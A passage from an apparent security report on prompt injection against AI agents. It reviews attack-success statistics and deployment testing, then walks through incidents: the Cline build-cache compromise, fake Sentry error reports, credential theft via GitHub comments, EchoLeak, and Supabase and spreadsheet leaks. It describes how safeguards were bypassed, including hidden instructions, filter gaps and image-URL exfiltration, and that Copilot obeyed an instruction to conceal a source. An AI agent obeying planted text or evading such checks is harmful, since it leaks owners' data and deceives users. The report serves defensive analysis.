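| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's adaptive attacks on coding | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
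| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The same attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Code in Auto Mode | An outside firm's 72 scenarios, ten attempts each | 0.00% | Heaton |

OpenAI ran the same tests on all three GPT-5.6 models, so their results can be compared. The two Claude coding results can also be compared, and they suggest that attacks succeed about a fifth as often on the newer model. The drop in successful attacks from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol is real progress only if OpenAI used equally strong attacks both times.

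Readers can't tell from the table whether OpenAI's models are safer than Anthropic's, because each company chose its own tasks, wrote or generated its own attacks and decided what to count. Anthropic made 200 attempts at each coding scenario, so a buyer should ask whether its 0.41 per cent is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If each attempt had a 0.41 per cent chance of success and all were independent, at least one of 200 attempts at a given scenario would succeed 56 per cent of the time.

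Buyers should also check that a robustness figure refers to indirect injection. GPT-6 Sol was 99.99 per cent robust in OpenAI's direct tests, but the attacker in those tests is the user, so they don't measure hijacking. In the corresponding tests of indirect injection, it was 97.13 per cent robust.

Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to a common measure because an outside company runs it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external indirect injection benchmark, presumably the same one. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the attacks, because Gray Swan gives developers the ones that succeeded against their own models, and developers can train against these. Gray Swan withholds other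 attacks to limit this effect.

Even cards from the same company may not be comparable with each other. When Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6, it relied partly on a new benchmark, whose results should not be compared with those from older tests. Results for one model also don't carry over to later releases such as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.

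#### How much a zero proves

The zero in the last row came from 720 attempts to hijack Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a mode that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. According to Heaton, the security researcher Johann Rehberger then developed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time in a small sample.

When no attack succeeds in a test, the formula for repeated attempts gives an upper limit on the true success rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives a p of about 3/n, the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible. For 720 independent attempts, the limit is about 0.4 per cent. But these attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, and if the repeats were so similar that they added no information, n is effectively 72 and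 the limit is about 4 per cent.

Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, and Rehberger's attack was different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

An attack success rate of zero can also mean that the benchmark has become too easy. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and counts outcomes such as data theft and ransomware. PromptArmor says it knows of no other benchmark in which an attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has succeeded, though the company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

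### Why the rate in the field will be different

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that work, but most of what an agent reads is not an attack. The expected number of hijackings per day is the number of items the agent reads that day, multiplied by the share that are hostile and by the success rate. Suppose an agent reads 2,000 emails a day, one in 10,000 contains an attack, and 0.5 per cent of attacks work. The agent would be hijacked on average once every 1,000 days, or about once every three years.

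Dziemian argues that a 0.5 per cent attack success rate is a serious risk because an agent may process thousands of external inputs a day. That would follow only if a large share of those inputs were attacks. The argument is much stronger for a firm that an attacker has targeted. If one attacker sends the same agent 200 attacks, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. Nobody has good figures for how common either situation is, because the searches of the open web did not cover company mailboxes.

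The competition also differed from ordinary use in ways that helped the attackers. They could read the conversation before writing the attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. The organisers asked developers to turn off the filters that some normally run alongside their models. They also disabled the extra reasoning step in most of the models, which may have made attacks more likely to succeed. In the reruns, attacks on Kimi K2 worked 35 per cent of the time without that step and 30 per cent with it.

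Other conditions made the attackers' job harder. They had to hide the result and succeed in one exchange, whereas a real attacker might send a series of messages. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single exchange. That description doesn't suit an owner who counts every harmful action, because the rates exclude actions that the agent's reply revealed. Calculating an expected loss would also require the cost of each outcome.

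### Testing a deployment

These rates don't apply to other systems, so an owner has to test the agent with its own tools, permissions and data. The online shop with the support agent could do this as follows.

1. Choose the harmful outcomes. The map of the agent's reach supplies them: the agent changes another customer's email address, refunds an order nobody complained about, or emails customer records to a stranger. The shop should build a copy of its systems with invented customers and no connection to real money or mail, then write code that checks the copy's records for each outcome. It should first ask the agent openly to do each of these things, to confirm that it can, and run ordinary tickets to see that it still does its job.

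2. Use adaptive attacks. Published attacks are a cheap start, but the people testing should then write new ones with full knowledge of the agent's instructions, tools and filters. They should place them only where an outsider could write, which for the shop means the tickets. As CAISI did, they should develop attacks on some tasks and measure them on others. They should also record how long they spent, because a zero after one afternoon is weaker evidence than a zero after a month.

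3. Repeat the attempts. The right number depends on how many tries an outsider would get before somebody noticed. Anyone can send the shop hundreds of tickets, while a supplier may send one invoice a month. The shop should vary the wording as well as rerunning the same text, and count both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios that fail at least once. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent, it needs about 300 independent attempts without a success.

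4. Report each outcome separately, with the counts. "Two changed addresses in 300 attempts" tells a manager more than an average that mixes address changes with harmless replies. The report should also separate the requests that the agent made from those that the connected system carried out, the distinction that Hagverdiyev measured. If the agent asked for 40 forbidden refunds and the refund system blocked them all, the permissions worked but the model did not resist, and a later change to the permissions could expose the shop.

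5. Retest after changes. A new model version can alter the result, and so can a new tool, a wider permission, an edited instruction or a new automatic process in a connected system. Old attacks are useful for checking that a known weakness has not come back. But CAISI's model had become much better at resisting old attacks when new ones raised the rate to 81 per cent, so each retest needs some fresh attacks too.

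## Agents that run code and publish software

In CAISI's tests, attackers often got an office agent to download and run a malicious script. Coding agents run programs as part of their ordinary work, so an attacker who hijacks one may already be able to do serious damage. The damage can also spread beyond the agent's owner to people who install the software it helps build.

### What coding agents can touch and who writes what they read

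Some coding agents run on a developer's own computer, where they edit source code and execute commands with the developer's permissions. That computer usually also holds credentials for the company's code repositories and cloud accounts. Other agents run inside a build system, which tests, packages and releases software automatically. The code-hosting site GitHub has a build system called GitHub Actions. It runs scripts, called workflows, when something happens in the repository, such as someone filing a bug report. Each workflow gets a temporary token for accessing the repository. Some also get passwords for a cloud account or for a package registry, a public site where other developers download finished software.

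For *GitInject* (2026), Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues searched GitHub in September and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's agent for GitHub Actions, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's. According to *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of what owners tell such agents to do, 29.9 per cent of workflows require a change to the repository or a release. About 77 per cent also set limits, such as which files the agent may edit. But these limits are only text in the model's input, so planted text can override them.

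Strangers write much of what these agents read. On a public project, anyone with a free account can usually report a bug or propose a change to the code. GitHub calls a proposed change a pull request, which includes a title, a description, comments and the changed files. Error logs may contain whatever a visitor's browser sent. Dependencies, the outside packages a program uses, include documentation and scripts written by the packages' developers.

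Attackers can also hijack agents through their plugins. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that the company AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Four major coding agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin but never checked that the code they received matched it.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow in which another agent, Anthropic's Claude, sorted bug reports. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start Claude by filing a report, and Claude could run any command on the build machine.

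The agent's own credentials would have raised few concerns in a permissions review. Its GitHub token could read the code and edit bug reports but could not change the code, and the only other secret in the job was the key used to pay for the model.

The bug-sorting agent had no standing authority to publish software, but an attacker could use it to do so through the build cache, where workflows store files so that they don't have to download them every time. The agent's workflow shared this cache with the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who could run code in the bug-sorting workflow could leave altered files in the cache, and the nightly workflow would then run them with access to the publishing credentials.

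Anyone with the nightly credentials could also replace the version that ordinary users install. Adnan Khan points out in *Clinejection* (2026) that the two stores for Cline's editor extension tied each token to a publisher rather than a single product. Cline's command-line program was on npm, a package registry that ties tokens to a package, but the nightly and main versions were the same package.

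#### The unanswered report and the wrong token

Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw in late December. On 1 January 2026 he reported it through GitHub's private form and by email. He wrote to a developer a week later, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

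Cline then began replacing its publishing credentials, but someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it did not list this one. The next day, Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to hold working Cline credentials for npm and one of the extension stores. He forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token.

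At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that the security company StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes later. A user account, rather than the usual workflow, had published it, and it lacked the provenance record that links a package to its source code. The release still stayed up for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean version and deprecated the bad one.

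Version 2.3.0 had about 4,000 downloads. The program normally gets around 90,000 a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours, according to a report by the security company Socket listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. The attacker therefore didn't need to persuade anyone to install the release. Some of the downloads probably came from automated builds or security scanners, so fewer developers may have been affected.

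The release added only a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline emphasises that the release delivered no malicious code and says it found no theft of user data. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without consent, because it keeps running in the background with broad access to the computer, and older versions had a serious security flaw. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rates the overall impact as low. That seems fair for what happened, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords.

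#### How firmly the stolen token is traced to the agent

Nobody has publicly proved that the attacker got the token by hijacking the agent. Khan showed that the hijacking was possible by testing it on his own copy of the repository, where Claude followed the planted text on every attempt. He did not reproduce the rest of the attack, and he later stressed that he had not openly tested Cline's real repository.

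Khan also examined the public records of Cline's nightly workflow. Several runs between 31 January and 3 February had failed in a way characteristic of a cache-tampering tool he had published. This is good evidence that somebody altered the cache. Khan called the bug-sorting agent the most obvious way in but wrote that it was "unclear" whether the intruder had used it. After the February release, he added that whoever published it was "presumably" the same person.

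Cline's post-mortem presents the agent workflow as the explanation for the incident, but it describes what an attacker "could" do with the agent and the cache, then moves to the failed revocation. It includes neither a malicious bug report nor a log of the agent acting on one. The official advisory, OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), attributes the release to a compromised token. Some later accounts make stronger claims than Khan or Cline. For example, Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed.

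The agent is still the most likely route. It was open to anyone for seven weeks, the signs of tampering fall within that period, and the nightly workflow held the npm token. An outsider could have found the flaw without Khan's help, because the security company Aikido had publicly described the same pattern and advised owners to restrict such agents' tools. But no evidence rules out another way of reaching the cache or the token.

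The two accounts agree on the dates and on the failed revocation, which Cline admitted to Khan on the day of the release, but they differ in emphasis. Khan warned that an attacker could send malware to millions of developers, while Cline stresses that only one package was affected. Cline had also told Khan on 10 February that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, which reduced the exposure. But that approval was a step in the release workflow, and anyone holding the token could publish to npm without running the workflow.

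#### Which boundary failed at each step

The table shows the route through the agent and then the events after Khan's report. Any one of the changes would probably have broken the attack chain.

| Step | Boundary that failed | Change that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's bug report starts the agent | Who can start the agent | Run it only on reports from people who may already edit the code |
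| The agent runs the stranger's code | Which tools the agent has | Let it only read files and label reports |
| Altered files reach the nightly workflow | Separation of public tasks from releases | Stop release workflows from using the shared cache |
| A nightly token can publish the main version | Separation of test and production releases | Publish nightly versions as a separate package with its own account |
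| Khan's report goes unanswered for 39 days | Handling of security reports | Have someone read and act on reports within days |
| The exposed token survives | Confirmation that revocation worked | Try the old token and check that npm rejects it |
| npm accepts the unauthorised release | How a release can reach the registry | Accept releases only from the project's own workflow |
| Users install the release within hours | How quickly users accept new versions | Wait two days before installing a new version |

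The first two changes would have helped only if the attacker came in through the agent. The last three would have protected users however the attacker got the token. The waiting period comes from Likhith, whose company sells a tool that enforces one. It works because other people usually detect a bad release quickly, as StepSecurity did here, but it also delays urgent security fixes.

Cline has since removed the agent workflow, stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials and begun testing revoked credentials directly. It now publishes to npm only through a method in which the registry checks which workflow produced a package, so there is no long-lived token to steal. Likhith writes that Cline's earlier releases had already used this method, whereas Cline's account suggests that it started with the clean version. In either case, npm was still accepting the old token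 on 17 February, and adding a safer way to publish doesn't help until the owner closes the old one.

### A false error report

In June 2026, Tenet Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, demonstrated an attack that it calls "agentjacking". The attack starts with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Visitors' browsers send these reports, so the website's code contains a public key that allows sending reports but not reading them. Anyone can copy the key and send a false report.

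Tenet Security sent false error reports containing text that looked like Sentry's own advice for fixing an error. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with the outstanding errors, the agent fetched the false report and ran the program it recommended. The program ran on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions. Tenet's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) lists cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories among the things a malicious program could have stolen.

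Muncaster's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports an 85 per cent success rate against popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, agents ran the code even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. Tenet describes this as controlled testing, but agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. These were real hijackings in that other companies' agents followed an outsider's instructions, but a researcher carried out the attack and the program was Tenet's own controlled package, as Hackread notes in *Agentjacking*.

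Tenet also counted 2,388 exposed organisations, but this is much weaker evidence because it counted organisations whose public keys would accept a false report. Many of them may have no agent that reads Sentry, or may not let the agent run new programs. Tenet also has a commercial interest in a large number, since it launched a product against such attacks about a week after publishing the research (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

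Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, and Sentry added a filter for suspicious content. The filter may miss a reworded report, and Sentry can't make the key secret without breaking its service. An agent's owner can, however, fix the boundary between reading a report and running a program. Running the agent in an isolated environment without the developer's credentials would leave the attacker with little to steal, though it would not stop the hijacking.

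### Pull requests and comments

Security engineer Aonan Guan tested agents that read pull requests, bug reports and the comments on them. Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), published in April, covers Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Two researchers at Johns Hopkins University helped extend the work from the first agent to the other two. Guan used test repositories, so all three cases are demonstrations.

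Each agent could run commands on a machine that also held credentials. The planted text got the agent to find those credentials and put them in a comment, a log or a proposed code change. The attacker could then read them on GitHub and did not need a separate server to receive them.

The Anthropic and Google agents can start automatically when an outsider submits something. Copilot starts only after someone on the project assigns it a bug report. Guan got past this human check by placing the instructions in a part of the report that GitHub does not display, so the person assigning the report saw only an innocent request.

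GitHub had also added three technical protections to Copilot. One withheld sensitive credentials from the commands the agent ran, another scanned its work for secrets before submission, and a firewall limited its network connections. Guan got past all three. The firewall did not stop the attack because Copilot has to send its work to GitHub, where the attacker could read it.

All three companies confirmed the findings, but their responses were limited:

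- Anthropic rated the problem 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid Guan $100. It blocked a command used in the demonstration and expanded its security guidance, while stating that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".
- Google paid $1,337 and added protective instructions to the model's input, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The agent kept the same tools.
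- GitHub first closed the report as a known issue. After Guan sent further evidence, it reopened the case and paid $500. It called the weakness an architectural limitation and said that it was exploring tighter restrictions.

None of the companies issued a public advisory at the time, as The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported, so owners running older versions may not have known that they were at risk. (Microsoft owns GitHub.)

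Guan argues that blocking individual commands is futile because other commands can do the same thing, and instead recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs. For instance, an agent that reviews code may never need to run a command. Removing that ability would also have stopped the second step in the Cline table.

Researchers later found more weaknesses in the same family of products. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* summarises attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex that they presented at the Black Hat security conference. In one attack, Gemini CLI ran code before its isolated environment had started. PointGuard AI says nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when the researchers disclosed these flaws.

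### How many build systems are exposed

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, searched 13,392 workflows for such weaknesses. They wrote a program that traces text from outsiders through a workflow to see whether it reaches an agent or a later script. They judged 496 of the workflows exploitable, or about one in 27. Of these, 343 were previously unknown. They reported 187 to the maintainers and had received 26 replies. The maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases.

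*We cannot simulate AI security research*, a July 2026 essay by the *GitInject* team, disputes what such counts mean, arguing that most reported attacks fail in practice because several defaults prevent them. For example, most agent workflows don't start automatically for outsiders, and the standard GitHub token expires quickly and works only in one repository. Wang and colleagues analysed workflow files and did not attack the live repositories. The maintainers' replies suggest that at least some of the 496 weaknesses are real, but 26 replies are too few to estimate how many.

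The Cline case fits both views. Its developers had turned off the restriction on who could start the agent, and Khan's reports suggest that an ordinary check of the workflow file could have found the problem. But the GitHub token's narrow permissions, one of the defaults on which the essay's argument depends, did not remove the danger, because an attacker could reach the publishing credentials through the cache.

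Isbarov and colleagues tested attacks by running real workflows in temporary repositories. In one comparison, they tried 69 ways of attacking a build system, and 14 worked. AgentDojo predicted only 4 of those 14 successes and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the 55 failures. It doesn't model where a build machine stores credentials or which connections it blocks, which determined whether the attacks worked. An owner who relies on a model's AgentDojo score could therefore miss a weakness in the build system around the model.

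In their main tests, agents from all four providers, including Cline, were vulnerable to at least one serious attack. The researchers deliberately used permissive configurations that let outsiders start every agent without approval. For Google's agent, they also changed the trigger so that pull requests from strangers had access to secrets. The results therefore apply to agents that owners have opened to the public, and the tests did not measure how many owners have done so.

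One of the most serious attacks used the files that hold a project's standing instructions for its coding agent. When an agent reviews a stranger's pull request, it may load the instruction file from the proposed version of the project and treat the stranger's text as the owner's instructions before the review begins. Reading the file only from code the owner has already accepted would prevent this.

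Requiring a maintainer to approve each run blocks all of these attacks until the maintainer approves a run. The agent then reads the same text with the same permissions, so approval helps only if the maintainer first inspects everything the agent will read, including the parts that GitHub hides.

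## Agents that query company data

Many office and analytics agents search a company's files, query its databases and write answers. Unlike coding agents, they can't run programs or release software, and some can't change anything at all. But an agent that can only read can still leak what it reads or give its user a false answer.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a manager asks an analytics agent which customers complained about late deliveries last month. The model receives the question and a description of the database, such as its table and column names, and writes a query in SQL, the language most company databases use. As with the invoice agent, the surrounding software sends the query under some account, and the model uses the returned rows to write another query or the answer.

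Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, uses a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history for material related to the question and adds what it finds to the model's input. The user doesn't choose which items it retrieves, so a stranger's email can end up in the input with a confidential file even if the user never opened the email.

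Outsiders write much of the data in a company's database, even though it may look internal. Customers write complaints and delivery notes, and website visitors type names and enquiries into forms. Each entry becomes a record, and an instruction planted in one can remain there for months until somebody asks the agent a question that retrieves it. Attackers can also plant instructions in shared documents, spreadsheets from suppliers and log entries.

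### Why read-only access doesn't prevent theft

Read-only access stops an agent from changing records. A thief doesn't need to change anything, only to have the agent read private data and put it in some output that reaches the outside. Microsoft (2025) describes four such outputs:

- **Images.** The agent's answer includes an image whose web address contains the stolen text. The user's browser requests the image in order to display it, and the request carries the text to the attacker's server.
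- **Links.** The answer contains a similar address as a link, which leaks the data if the user clicks it.
- **Tool calls.** The agent sends an email, or writes somewhere the attacker can read, such as a public code repository.
- **Covert channels.** If an outsider can see whether the agent used a certain tool, each use or non-use can answer one yes-or-no question. Twenty such answers are enough to give away a six-digit code.

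With images and links, the agent only writes text, and the program that displays the answer makes the external connection that completes the lethal trifecta. A review of the agent's tools and database permissions would therefore not reveal the problem.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack worked only if the employee later asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. In Aim Labs' tests, questions on various topics did so.

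Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the chat so far and whatever Copilot had retrieved from the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams messages. An attacker could have asked for the most sensitive item Copilot had retrieved, but would not have got everything the employee could open.

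Copilot could not send email itself, and several safeguards were meant to prevent the planted text from causing a data leak, but the researchers bypassed all of them.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for incoming text | Detect instructions meant for the assistant | The email read like a request to a human colleague |
| Link filter | Remove outside addresses from answers | It did not recognise every way of writing an address |
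| List of permitted sites | Stop the browser loading images from unknown servers | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch content from other servers |
| Source references | Show the user which documents an answer relied on | Copilot followed an instruction not to mention the email |

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The link filter and the list of permitted sites were ordinary software, so they were deterministic. But the guarantee covers only the cases the programmers thought of, and in EchoLeak both had gaps.

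Microsoft had begun fixing the flaw by April 2025 and finished in May with a change to its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs announced the research. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, also report no evidence of misuse, although they call it the first "real-world" attack of its kind. The flaw was in a real product, but only the researchers are known to have exploited it.

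Ravia writes that, to Aim Labs' knowledge, no setting available to customers could have prevented the attack. Customers could still have limited what it reached, for instance by using Microsoft's option to label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced ways to exclude outside messages from Copilot's input in some situations. Excluding these messages addresses the cause more directly, but it makes Copilot less useful to people whose work consists of answering them.

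A year later, the security company Varonis found another way to take data from Copilot, called SearchLeak. This attack required the victim to click once on a link that carried the attacker's instructions into Copilot's search. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* lists the victim's mailbox, OneDrive and SharePoint among the data at risk. The data again left through a trusted Microsoft service, this time Bing. A list of permitted sites therefore protects an owner only if no service on it forwards requests elsewhere. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak and knew of no malicious use. It also suggested letting Copilot index less content, which would limit the damage from future flaws too.

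### Databases and connected business tools

In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated a similar theft from a database hosted by Supabase, whose customers are mostly app developers. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the attack. The coding agent Cursor is connected to the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to tools. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains planted instructions. Cursor follows them, reading private tables and copying their contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

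Supabase's row-level security is a set of database rules that determine which rows each user may see. The agent connected under a service role that is exempt from these rules. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) denies that its connector bypasses row-level security, but acknowledges that the connector had higher privileges in this case. The disagreement is largely about wording, since the rules restricted ordinary users but not the agent.

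Read-only access would have blocked this theft, because the agent had to write to the ticket. Supabase now recommends read-only access by default and enforces it with a database user that cannot write, which is a much stronger safeguard than telling the model not to write. Yet in its 2025 article, the company called prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode. Supabase had also wrapped query results in warnings to the model and experimented with classifiers, and it found that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

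Supabase's firmest advice is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live records of real customers. Developers can use a test database or an anonymised copy instead. The advice doesn't help a company that wants an agent to answer questions about its real customers. Supabase said no customer had reported a leak through the connector.

The security company Zenity presented AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on office agents, at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* (2025) reports that agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio leaked entire customer databases, and that a document given to ChatGPT to summarise could make it search the user's Google Drive for secrets. OpenAI and Microsoft issued patches, but some other vendors declined to change anything because they considered the behaviour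 intended, so buyers can't assume that a published weakness will be fixed.

### What researchers found in 2026

#### Customer databases

Sales software often turns submissions from a public web form directly into customer records. The Hacker News (September 2025) described an attack called ForcedLeak, in which text from such a form made Salesforce's Agentforce agent send out details of sales prospects in an image request. The request went to an expired domain that an outsider could take over. Salesforce recovered the domain and limited its agents to trusted web addresses.

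Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) covers another attack on Agentforce through a public form. The agent returned the data by email, so a limit on web addresses would not necessarily stop the attack. Researchers also found that text in a SharePoint form could make a Microsoft Copilot agent email customer data to an attacker. Salesforce and Microsoft patched these flaws.

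#### Spreadsheets

Spreadsheet formulas can request data from the web, so an assistant that can edit a sheet may be able to send data out even without its own network tool. PromptArmor's *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* reports that Ramp's spreadsheet agent could insert such formulas without asking the user. Ramp said it had resolved the problem by 16 March 2026.

Microsoft disclosed a related flaw in Excel the same month. Office Watch quotes Microsoft's warning that an attacker could make Copilot's agent mode send data out through "unintended network egress", again without the user clicking anything. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26144* (2026) lists exploitation as "none", but US officials made that assessment the day after the flaw became public, so it doesn't cover later attempts.

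Other products may have the same weakness. According to PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, every major spreadsheet platform added AI features within about two years, and many outside companies sell assistants too. A firm may therefore have several agents working on the same financial model, each with different limits on outside connections.

#### Dashboards

Grafana is a program that displays business and technical data on dashboards. SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* describes an attack in which planted text reached Grafana's AI assistant and data left through an image. Noma Security, which found the attack, said the theft needed no action by the user. Grafana Labs disputes this. Its security chief said the user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the malicious instructions, even after it had pointed them out.

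If Grafana is right, the practical risk was small, and the main defect was the check on image addresses, which the company quickly patched. Grafana found no evidence of misuse. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without an independent test. An outside security specialist told SecurityWeek that the risk depends on how Grafana is deployed, including whether the owner has turned on the AI features and restricted outgoing connections.

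#### Data warehouses

A data warehouse combines records from a company's other systems for analysis, so an agent there may reach more data than an agent in any single department. PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* reports that planted text could make Cortex Code, a coding agent for Snowflake's warehouse, steal or delete any data its user could access. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 5 February 2026, and Snowflake fixed it on 28 February.

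In May, Snowflake (2026) extended its run-time protection against planted instructions to its other data agents. An administrator can turn it on for the whole account with one setting. Like Microsoft's classifier, it can stop only the attacks it recognises. Identity Defined Security Alliance's *When your Snowflake AI agent can query everything you can query* describes a weakness that such detection does not fix. A Cortex agent has the permissions of the user or role that invoked it, and companies often give those roles broad access because nobody has made time to narrow it.

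### What database permissions change

Suppose a delivery company has 2 million customers. An analyst looks after 400 of them and every Monday asks an agent to summarise their complaints. The database holds each customer's name, address, bank details, delivery history and complaints. The agent can't change any of this data. Its answers appear in a browser that loads images. One of the analyst's customers has planted an instruction in a complaint.

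If the agent uses a service account, the database can't distinguish one analyst's queries from another's. The account must be able to read all 2 million records to serve every analyst, although this task needs only 400. If the agent inherits the analyst's access, the database returns only those 400.

The agent's level of access can matter far more than the choice of model. Suppose the complaint hijacks the agent 5 per cent of the time, and the attacker then takes every record the agent can reach. The average loss per attempt is 0.05 × 2,000,000 = 100,000 records with the service account, and 0.05 × 400 = 20 with the analyst's access. A model that attackers hijack only 0.5 per cent of the time would cut the average loss with the service account to 10,000 records, which is still 500 times the loss with the analyst's access and the original model.

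These figures exaggerate how many records one attack would steal, because 2 million records won't fit in a model's input, let alone in an image URL. An attacker would probably ask for a few valuable records instead. But the service account gives the attacker more records to choose from, since the agent can look up any customer by name.

**Row-level permissions** limit the agent to 400 records. The database applies the filter itself, so any SQL the model writes can return only the analyst's customers. The filter also keeps the planted complaint away from agents working for other analysts. With the service account, anyone's question about complaints might retrieve it. The protection fails if the agent's account is exempt from the rules, as in the Supabase demonstration, or if the company relies on instructing the model to look at the right customers.

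**Restricted views** limit which details the agent sees. A view is a saved query that works like a table, and the company could create one with delivery histories and complaints but no names, addresses or bank details. The agent's account must have no access to the full table, or the model can query that instead. Some complaints will still contain names because people sign them. The company could replace the text of each complaint with a category chosen by staff, which would also remove the planted instruction. However, the agent could then no longer summarise what customers had written.

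**Blocking outbound connections** closes the routes by which data can leave, without changing what the agent can read. The block has to cover the program that displays the answer as well as the server the agent runs on, because the analyst's browser requests any images and opens any links in the answer. It also has to cover every tool the agent can use. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* showed in August 2026 that Atlassian's office agent could leak project tickets and documents despite an organisation's controls on web search.

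| Setup | What the agent can read | What an attacker could take |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | Everything about 2 million customers | Any of it |
| Service account and restricted view | Deliveries and complaints of 2 million customers | Any of those, with names only where a complaint includes them |
| Service account and outbound block | Everything about 2 million customers | Nothing if the block is complete, any of it if one route stays open |
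| Analyst's access | Everything about 400 customers | Any of it |
| Analyst's access and restricted view | Deliveries and complaints of 400 customers | Any of those, with names only where a complaint includes them |
| All three measures | Deliveries and complaints of 400 customers | Nothing if the block is complete, otherwise the same as in the row above |

Blocking every route would prevent the theft, but EchoLeak and SearchLeak show that even Microsoft struggles to find them all. Narrower permissions limit the loss whichever route the attacker finds, so the company should probably start with them. Even without an attack, an agent on the service account could show the analyst customer records the analyst has no right to see, and narrower permissions prevent that too.

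### When the agent returns the wrong figure

None of these three measures reliably stops an attacker who wants to change the agent's answer rather than steal data. The false answer goes to the user, so no data has to leave the company, and the agent may need only records it is authorized to read.

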